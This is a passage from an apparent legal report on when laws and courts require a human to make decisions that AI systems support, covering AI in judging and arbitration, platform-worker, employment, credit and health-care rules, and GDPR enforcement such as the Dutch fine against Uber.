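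The court presidents have few concerns about programs that follow fixed rules, such as calculators for legal costs. They are warier of systems that learn from data, because a judge who cannot adequately follow the basis of a decision cannot take responsibility for it. But they do not treat every use of an opaque model as a problem. Their example is a language model that summarises a case about an assault beside a park bench. The German word *Bank* means both a bench and a bank, and nobody can trace how the model arrived at the right meaning. The judge can still check the summary against the file, so her decision need not be opaque.

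A separate argument, made by Paar (2026), is that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications, and that these are differences in kind that better models will not remove. This argument is more persuasive for a custody hearing than for a dispute over an unpaid invoice. The constitutional argument does not depend on it, since Article 92 would still require a judge even if a program handled invoices perfectly.

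### Statutes and court policies

The French rule of 1978 against basing judgments on automated profiles is still in force, in updated wording, as Article 47 of the data protection act. A human judge who relies on such a profile can still breach it, because the sentence on courts omits the word "solely". The article applies only to programs that evaluate someone's personality, so it would not cover one that calculated damages for a late delivery.

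Article 15 of Italy's AI law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Maglione, writing when the rule was still a bill, described it as a clear limit on tools that courts and law firms were already using. Because the article covers evidence, a judge who let a chatbot decide which witness to believe would breach it even if she wrote and signed the judgment herself.

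The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* summarises the Italian law as confining AI to auxiliary functions. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the justice minister regulates how AI is used in court administration. Auxiliary work is not fully separate from judging, because software that organises files can also affect what a judge notices in them. The German court presidents would allow the administration or outside companies to program such systems only under effective control by the judiciary.

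China and Brazil rely on policies made within the judiciary. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and allows its results to be used only for reference. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution allows judges to use generative AI as an aid, but not as an autonomous decision-maker, and leaves them fully responsible for the result. Such policies are easier to update than a constitution, but they give litigants less certainty, because the institution that sets the limit also has a caseload to reduce and so has a reason to loosen it.

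### What European law adds

Under *Recital 61* in the AI Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is not binding by itself, and no article of the Act turns this sentence into a prohibition. The German court presidents point out that the "robojudge" is not among the practices banned by Article 5. Instead, the Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

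A country whose constitution allowed it could therefore argue that the AI Act permits a machine to decide small civil claims under effective human oversight. Opponents of such a scheme would cite the recital when arguing about what "effective" means. The GDPR would not necessarily prevent the scheme either, because it makes an exception for decisions authorised by law.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not explicitly require the tribunal to be human. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on a machine judge, but it has described a tribunal in terms that fit people. In *Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), it held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see what moral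 integrity would mean for a program. But the case was about irregular appointments, and the question of a machine judge did not arise.

The Convention may also allow a machine to decide first. The Strasbourg court has long accepted that a body that does not meet the requirements of Article 6 may decide a civil dispute if a court that does meet them can then examine the facts and the law in full. So a state could let software rule on a claim for a €300 repair if either side could then take the whole dispute to a judge. Article 6 probably guarantees access to a human judge at some stage, but not at the first stage of every case. A claimant who gives up after the automated ruling would never have the case heard by a human judge.

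### When a human judge uses a machine

Courts have rarely had to rule on robot judges, but several have had to decide how far a human judge may rely on software. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge had Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and mentioned his high risk when sentencing him to six years in prison.

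Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret, and that his sentence should be based on him as an individual rather than on statistics about a group. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

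These limits are weak. Loomis's sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and there was no practical way to check. A judge can nearly always cite the offence and criminal record as independent reasons for a sentence. In France, Article 47 would have given Loomis a much better argument, because he would only have had to show that the score was a basis for the sentence.

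In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a labour judge had violated due process by using ChatGPT. A mother had asked that her autistic son's health insurer exempt him from fees and provide transport to his therapy. On appeal, the judge put legal questions about the case to ChatGPT and copied both the questions and the answers into his reasons. As Herrera explains in a note for the Universidad Externado, the ruling also concerns judicial independence and impartiality.

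The court found no violation, because the judge had reached his decision and the reasons for it before he used ChatGPT. It allowed judges to use such tools if they do so transparently, check the output, and do not delegate their reasoning to the tools. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to send the ruling to every judicial office, and the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) wrote a question-and-answer guide to the ruling.

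The order in which a judge decides and consults a chatbot is relevant, but it is a poor general test. A judge who has already made up his mind gains little from the chatbot's answer unless he is willing to change his mind, and if he is willing, his decision was not final when he asked. Outsiders will also rarely know whether he decided before he asked.

The British tax judge Christopher McNall avoided part of this problem by disclosing his use of AI himself. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), taxpayers wanted the tax authority to hand over documents in eleven appeals about capital gains tax and offshore trusts, and McNall granted part of the request. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he based his use of AI on a 2024 practice direction that encourages judges to use any available tools to produce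 decisions swiftly. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* calls the decision apparently the first of its kind published in Britain.

McNall considered the application well suited to AI because both sides had argued entirely in writing. Legal Futures quotes him as noting that he had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anybody's honesty. This boundary is more useful than the one in T-323 because it depends on the type of case, which everyone can see, and not on the order of the judge's thoughts. But McNall also observed that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, so he disclosed his use of AI by choice, and another judge could lawfully have decided not to.

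### What a litigant can prove

An Italian judge in Oristano, Sardinia, accidentally left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil judgment. In it, the chatbot offered to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling. The losing company appealed. According to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*, the appeal court held that traces of a conversation do not prove that the judge delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of evidence or the final decision. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

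The Cagliari ruling is reasonable on the available evidence, because the fragment is equally consistent with a judge who decided the case himself and wanted help with a paragraph. But the best evidence of what he asked would be the rest of the conversation, which the company does not have. If litigants must prove delegation without seeing the chat, most of the judges found to have violated Article 15 will be those who copied and pasted carelessly.

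A score from AI-detection software should not decide whether anyone gets a hearing. In 2026 Colombia's Supreme Court rejected an appeal as machine-written after a program called Winston AI rated it only 7% human. Sud.ua's *Суд у Колумбії відхилив апеляцію через підозру у використанні ШІ* reports that a lawyer then ran the court's own ruling through the same program, which rated it 93% machine-written. Another lawyer tested a court document from 2019, before modern chatbots existed, and got 95%. That result suggests the program can mislabel human writing, so the 93% rating does not show that the Supreme Court used AI.

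An American appeal court took a more promising approach in October 2026 by examining the quality of the judge's reasons. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal judge in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law restricting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that his order misidentified parties, cited an appeal decision that does not exist, quoted invented legislative text and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The district court explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and called the errors clerical.

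The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the later injunction and ordered that a different judge take over. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's criticism at length. Besides the use of AI, the court criticised the judge for getting the law wrong and for removing the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Whether a judge can give such an explanation is a test of who decided, because a judge who reached her own conclusion should be able to say whether it still holds once a false premise is removed. An appeal court can apply this test by reading the published reasons, without a chat log or an AI detector.

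An appeal can catch a judge's reliance on a machine only when the machine makes visible mistakes. An Oklahoma judge has acknowledged that an order he drafted with help from ChatGPT cited two cases that do not exist, which anyone with a legal database could have discovered. An appeal court would find nothing wrong with a fluent draft that had real citations and a defensible result, even if the judge had signed it without reading it.

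### Arbitration as a test case

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and they can choose who it is, which people in court usually cannot do. If both parties want a machine and understand the risks, the argument for requiring a human is weaker than in court, where one side never agreed to be there.

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since 3 November 2025. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a service for two-party construction disputes decided without a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) reports that it extracts the issues, summarises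 the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final.

Demand for the AI arbitrator was slow at first. Both parties must opt in, as the lawyer Sinnott notes, and a party that expects to lose has little reason to speed up the case. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. But the association has since extended it to commercial cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

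The service tests whether parties will accept a person who reviews the result instead of working it out. It does not test whether an award needs a human author, because a person still approves the award. The arbitrator's job resembles that of the bank clerk with a recommendation on her screen, except that both sides knew about the arrangement and chose it.

Some laws would prevent the association from removing the human. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in domestic cases, and Dutch arbitration law also provides for the appointment of natural persons. The French rule does not cover international arbitration, where the main obstacle is enforcement. Under the New York Convention of 1958, most countries enforce foreign awards but may refuse those that are contrary to their public policy. If no human approved a builder's award,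 the courts where the customer keeps its money might refuse to enforce it. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) already advises international parties to manage the risks of the present version, which has a human reviewer.

The parties could probably get much of what they want through an ordinary contract in which both agree to accept a named program's calculation of the price of defective work. A court could enforce that promise, subject to the usual limits on unfair terms, without treating the program as an arbitrator. In the EU, however, the parties' consent would not by itself remove the AI Act's duties. Under Recital 61, systems for alternative dispute resolution should count as high-risk if they do the same kind of work as judicial support tools and the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

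### Who sorts the file

The rules on human judges determine who must give the judgment and answer for it, but they do much less to regulate who reads the file first. Yet Palmirani argues that algorithmic tools actively influence the conditions under which judges decide. In German civil procedure, for example, if one side asserts a fact and the other does not dispute it, the judge normally accepts it as true without taking evidence. Whoever sorts the facts into disputed and undisputed can therefore settle part of the case.

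Some software now does this sorting by extracting facts from the parties' submissions and labelling them, so that a court can group similar cases or insert the text into a judgment. German lawyers disagree about whether such a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It could qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, but the Act also lists help with researching and interpreting facts among the high-risk uses. The court presidents favour assessing the specific risk, including the risk of automation bias from the machine's preselection. According to heise online, the justice ministry takes the simpler view that the Act treats decision support in court proceedings as high-risk.

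If the system is high-risk, the obvious people to oversee it are the judges who use it. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines this arrangement, in which a judge reviews each output and decides whether to follow it. This fits judicial independence better than having an administrator oversee the judge, but it also means that judges with a backlog must check the tool meant to reduce it. The court presidents also warn of a "default effect", in which people keep a ready-made option even when they are sceptical of the system and could easily change the option.

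Suppose a court receives 3,000 claims from airline passengers for €250 each, and the airline blames a storm. One passenger's lawyer disputes the storm in a badly written paragraph, but the software marks the storm as undisputed. The judge reads the software's summary, applies the law correctly and signs a judgment for the airline. A human judge has given the judgment, as Article 92 requires, and she is answerable for it. In Germany the claim is normally too small for an appeal, so a second judge may never read the lawyer's objection.

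## Which decisions about work, credit and health care need a human?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers any solely automated decision with serious effects, so people often have to argue about whether the decision in their case qualifies. Some newer laws name the specific decisions they cover. Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU, California and Colorado have adopted rules on suspending a courier's account, dismissing an employee, refusing a loan and denying medical treatment. The rules differ mainly in how much the software must have influenced the decision before they apply, and in what the human decision-maker or reviewer must do.

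### Suspending a courier's account

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, about 43 million people in the EU work this way, and the practice has spread from food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

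Under Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful to the worker, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees. It has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform cannot rely on the courier's consent or argue that automation is necessary for the contract. It also has no exception for emergencies, so if software flags at night that a stranger may be using a driver's account, the platform needs somebody on duty to suspend it.

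The directive does not define what it means to take a decision, so a platform could give a junior clerk two hundred flagged accounts a day and claim that a human took each decision. The Amsterdam judges who found Uber's reviews largely symbolic would probably reject that claim. National courts must also be able to order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential records of what the clerk did. Article 10(2) requires staff who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. This would help a clerk whose manager marks her down for every override. But Article 10(2) concerns people who monitor the effects of automated decisions, and it does not clearly cover the employee who signs a suspension.

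Under Article 11, the platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or compensate her if correction is impossible. Because the correction deadline runs from the decision rather than from her request, a courier who complains on the tenth day may get her reply on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction was due.

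Most couriers cannot use these rights yet, because a worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her government has put it into national law. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft, and reported that France's labour minister had admitted the country would be late.

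The European Commission can take governments that are late in implementing a directive to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing one on whistleblowers. Until Germany implements the directive on platform work, a courier in Berlin whose account an algorithm closes has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR instead.

### Dismissing an employee in California

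California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law bars public and private employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) suggests using managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This is stricter than most rules on human review, under which a reviewer who found no evidence for or against the output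 could let it stand.

The Act's weakness is that it also lets a supervisor corroborate the software's output with the data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because his handheld scanner recorded too few parcels. His supervisor counts the parcels in the scanner log and gets the same number. If the scanner was broken, her count only repeats its error. She would have learned more by checking his packing station, but the Act does not require her to.

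An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must say so in a separate written notice when it tells the employee the decision. The notice must confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact person and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can then request a description of his own data that the system used, but he cannot demand a second review.

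The Act does not define "primarily", so an employer has an incentive to describe its software as one factor among several. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The National Law Review reports that SB 947 specifically excludes gig workers. The published text has no separate clause on them, and the exclusion seems to come from late wording changes. The bill still covered "deactivation", the industry's word for closing a worker's account, when the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed it in June (*SB 947*, 2026). The final version replaces "worker" with "employee" almost everywhere and drops deactivation from the main rules. SB 947 therefore does not protect gig workers unless the law treats them as employees, even though they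 are the most likely to lose their income to an algorithm and the EU directive was written to protect them.

Employees have limited remedies too. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to the National Law Review, employees can sue for these penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, and these suits can also bring injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. But the packer cannot recover his lost wages under SB 947. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A federal bill would let workers sue for actual damages or for up to $20,000 per violation, though it is unlikely to advance, according to the National Law Review.

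### Refusing a loan or medical treatment

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets lenders use software to make the first decision and gives applicants a right to human intervention afterwards. National laws must apply it from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Under Article 18(8), reproduced in Lawplayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a consumer has this right whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

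"Involves" is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", so an applicant can ask for an explanation and a review even if a loan officer weighed a score together with her payslips. The lender cannot avoid this by adding an employee to the procedure. But the directive, like the GDPR, does not specify when the reviewer must change the result.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban covers only outcomes that are bad for the patient, a limit similar to the one in the European Commission's 1992 draft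 on automated decisions.

SB 1120 is the only one of these laws that requires the human to hold a professional licence. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who signs denials without reading the files. But the insurer still decides how many files she gets, and the law sets no minimum time for each.

### Colorado and California's privacy rules

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the earlier act's duty of care and mandatory risk assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

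The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies if a system's output "materially influences" one of these decisions, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then request "meaningful human review", which the act defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. She must understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. She must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

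The organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses thousands of $200 loans could argue that reviewing one costs more than the loan would earn. The attorney general must issue rules on the review by January 2027 and could narrow this exception. Only he can enforce the act, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. In employment, the act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so most gig workers are probably outside it, as in California.

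California's privacy regulations, whose requirements for automated decisions also begin in 2027, cover some people whom SB 947 omits, including independent contractors. According to an article on Mondaq, the requirements apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if she reviews the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision, but can offer an appeal to a human instead. The opt-out also has exceptions for some hiring decisions and for assigning work and pay, though applicants keep their rights to notice and access.

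| Law | Decision covered | What the human must do | When | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Take the decision | Before it takes effect; review on request | Workers and their representatives; data protection authorities can fine |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on a system | Corroborate the output or drop it | Before the decision | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors; employees only for state penalties |
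| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explain, hear the consumer and review | On request | Depends on national law |
| SB 1120 (California) | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | Decide, as a competent licensed clinician | Before the decision | State insurance and health-plan regulators |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Adverse decisions in seven fields that a system materially influenced | Weigh primary evidence without defaulting to the output | On request, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
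| Privacy regulations (California) | Significant decisions in which technology substantially replaces people | Review the output, with authority to change the result | Before the decision, or on appeal | State privacy agency and attorney general |

The trigger words matter most when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose a bank's model supplies one of five factors that a loan officer weighs. The applicant would have no rights under rules that apply only when the decision is solely automated, the bank relies primarily on the model, or the model substantially replaces the officer. But the model may well materially influence the outcome, which would give the applicant rights under the Colorado act. The assessment also involves automated processing, so the applicant would have rights under the Consumer Credit Directive.

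### The wording that a token reviewer fails

A clerk could have full authority and a training certificate, yet spend ten seconds on each file and confirm every recommendation. Under the Platform Work Directive, her employer can at least argue that a human made the decisions. Under SB 947, she can compare the output with the data behind it and call that corroboration. She also appears to meet California's privacy test on paper, although the Mondaq article warns that a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendations may be seen as rubber-stamping them.

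The reviewer fails Colorado's definition, which is the hardest of the six to satisfy with a token review. Most of the others describe her position, such as her authority or qualifications, which an employer can arrange without changing any outcome. Colorado's also describes her conduct. For a loan, primary evidence would presumably mean payslips and bank statements, and a log can show whether she opened them. It is harder to prove that she defaulted to the system's output, though planted errors like those the Dutch regulator and AESIA recommend would help.

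SB 1120 comes close, because the clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. It probably protects more people, because its rule applies before every denial, whether or not the patient complains, and an insurer cannot use the clinician's cost as an excuse. Colorado's definition is better, but the right it created is weaker, because people must request a review, a company may refuse it on grounds of cost, and people cannot enforce the right in court themselves.

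A legislature could combine the two. The Platform Work Directive sets only minimum standards, and 23 EU countries missed its deadline. Those that have not yet written their rules on account suspensions could require the person who decides to examine the primary evidence first, and forbid them from accepting the software's proposal by default.

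## How have these rules been enforced?

Several of the newer laws do not apply yet, so most enforcement in Europe has relied on Article 22 of the GDPR and the information duties that go with it. In the largest case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for letting software block drivers' accounts. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion from the Irish authority in 2023 over data transfers.

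### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the GDPR required the Dutch authority to lead the case. It opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The complaint led to three fines, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. The second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending their data outside the EU. The third came with the decision on automated blocking, six years after the complaint.

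The Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention in two Uber practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud. It also blocked drivers whose customer ratings were too low, permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare. A detour around a closed road can look the same in the data as one taken to raise the fare, and according to the regulator's findings, nobody at Uber checked which it was before the software blocked the account.

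The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities cooperate.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows up to 4%. PPC Land calculates that it equals about 72% of the total GDPR fines European authorities imposed in 2025. The regulator used the 2025 turnover even though the case covers events up to 2022, so a long procedure does not always favour a growing company.

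In IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and that it ended the practices years ago. The figure of 126 gives Uber limited support because it covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which fits poorly with its claim that it never did, though the wording may be a loose paraphrase. When The Next Web reported the fine, neither side had published the full decision, so outsiders could not check the regulator's evidence on permanent removals.

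Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board noted on 8 October that there was no final court decision, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), from early November, mentions none.

IO+ expects regulators and courts to use the appeal to distinguish a system that flags a case for a person from one whose recommendation is effectively the decision. The appeal may not settle this, because if the court agrees that no person was involved, it does not have to say how much involvement would have been enough. It would have to do so only if Uber shows that staff reviewed the permanent removals. In the 2023 Amsterdam litigation, even a protocol requiring two members of Uber's risk team to agree before deactivating a driver for fraud did not persuade the appeal court. For the temporary suspensions, Uber's better argument is probably that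 losing a few days' income is not a serious enough effect.

Britain's looser rules would not necessarily have saved Uber either, as Mills & Reeve point out, because their safeguards would still have applied.

### What the other cases turned on

Earlier enforcement cases are hard to count. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, surveyed more than 70 cases up to April 2022. Only 19 were court rulings, and the rest include opinions and general guidance as well as enforcement decisions. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database that listed 3,059 GDPR fines of all kinds in 2026, is also an incomplete guide. It lists the articles behind a Hamburg fine over automated credit refusals as "unknown", so a search for Article 22 would miss that case.

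Many of the cases about automated decisions have been decided on grounds other than the ban. Spain's regulator fined CaixaBank €6 million in January 2021 and €3 million that September over its profiling of customers. Although the bank had told customers they could ask for human intervention and contest the decisions, the regulator held in the first case that Article 22 did not apply, because employees used their own judgement when they set prices and granted credit. It fined the bank because the bank had not explained the profiling properly and so had no valid consent for it. The second fine also rested on poorly informed consent, and the regulator made no finding on Article 22.

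Two German fines involved solely automated decisions. One was in 2023, when the Berlin data protection commissioner fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 after its software rejected a man's credit card application. The bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. The commissioner said he could not meaningfully contest the refusal without knowing the reasons for it (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2023). The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists breaches of both the right to contest in Article 22(3) and the right to information.

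The Hamburg case was similar. Software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. The city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined the company €492,000 for the poor explanations, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The commissioner had reduced the amount considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted the fine.

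In Italy, the regulator held that Article 22 covered the algorithm that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to assign shifts to about 8,000 riders. It also found that Deliveroo should have assessed the risks to riders beforehand (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna).

Austria's regulator applied the ban directly in September 2025, in a case about the credit agency KSV1870. An energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer because of the agency's credit assessment. According to PPC Land, the regulator held that calculating and passing on the risk indicators was itself a prohibited automated decision, much as the Court of Justice had reasoned about SCHUFA.

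Uber's 2026 fine brings the total to seven decisions. The ban was the main issue in two of them, Uber and KSV1870. Four were mainly about what the company had told people, and Deliveroo is a mixed case. Seven decisions are too few to show how common each kind is across Europe, but it makes sense that regulators often rely on transparency rules. They can prove a missing explanation from the company's own letters, whereas proving that a decision was solely automated requires finding out what the company's employees actually did.

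Employers and public bodies can usually show that a person was involved in the decision. The Hague District Court, for example, held that the Dutch police did not decide gun licences solely by a computerised psychological test, because the chief constable also considered a background check and the applicant's own account. But he rejected applicants who failed the test unless something clearly cast doubt on the result. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna described this ruling before the SCHUFA judgment, and a court might now be less willing to accept a procedure that follows an automated result by default.

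### Why cases are rare and slow

Regulators often depend on complaints, and many people do not know they have anything to complain about. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. People who know about the right may still not know that a machine made the decision. The privacy group noyb says people are frequently unaware that companies use their data for credit scoring, according to datenschutz notizen.

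People who suspect that software made a decision about them have to get the evidence from the company. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille who organised protests against Uber in 2019 and then lost access to the app without explanation. He believed an algorithm had disconnected him. He had asked Uber for all the data it held about him, but says it refused or sent only part of it. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who helped drivers with such requests, says it was difficult even to find out where to send them. He pressed Uber for months and eventually went to its headquarters in Amsterdam.

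The rules that should have given drivers this evidence therefore needed enforcing too. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that Uber had provided guidance notes for drivers only in English and had answered requests for data in a form that was not easily accessible. The decision came more than three years after the complaint.

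Cross-border cases have extra steps. The Dutch authority investigated Uber, while CNIL helped analyse the evidence and then examined the draft decision. In the KSV1870 case, the Austrian regulator reached its decision just thirteen months after the complaint. The comparison is rough because the Austrian complaint was narrower and the SCHUFA judgment had already settled the main legal question.

Regulators also have far more cases than they can pursue to a fine. The Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. In July 2026 the Board warned that the authorities were under strain from the volume of complaints, and that AI was contributing to it.

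Appeals can delay payment for years. Uber is still contesting its fines of 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies. Small fines can take years too. In January 2018, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Italy's regulator ruled against a car-sharing company that set personalised prices automatically. The Italian Supreme Court did not confirm the €60,000 fine until November 2021.

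### What the drivers get

Fines go to the state, so the 171 drivers will not receive any of the €825 million even if Uber loses its appeal.

An order to change the system can matter more to people it will judge in future. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that authorities added such orders in virtually all cases where they held automated decision-making unlawful, for example telling the company to stop or to delete the data. Under the 1995 Directive, CNIL ordered French universities to add meaningful human intervention to their automated admissions procedure. The Austrian regulator restricted KSV1870's processing and required both the agency and the energy supplier to disclose more.

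A regulator can also issue a reprimand, which records the breach but does not by itself cost the company money or require a new procedure. The Berlin commissioner reprimanded a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The company challenged the reprimand in court and lost in August 2026, PPC Land reports.

The AI Act should make it easier for regulators to order changes. They could require a high-risk system to have a working override button without first proving that any particular decision was solely automated. But the Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027.

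People who want a remedy for themselves often have to go to court. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties for withholding information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that the amount grew by €4,000 for each further day Uber failed to comply. The penalties did not replace the drivers' lost income.

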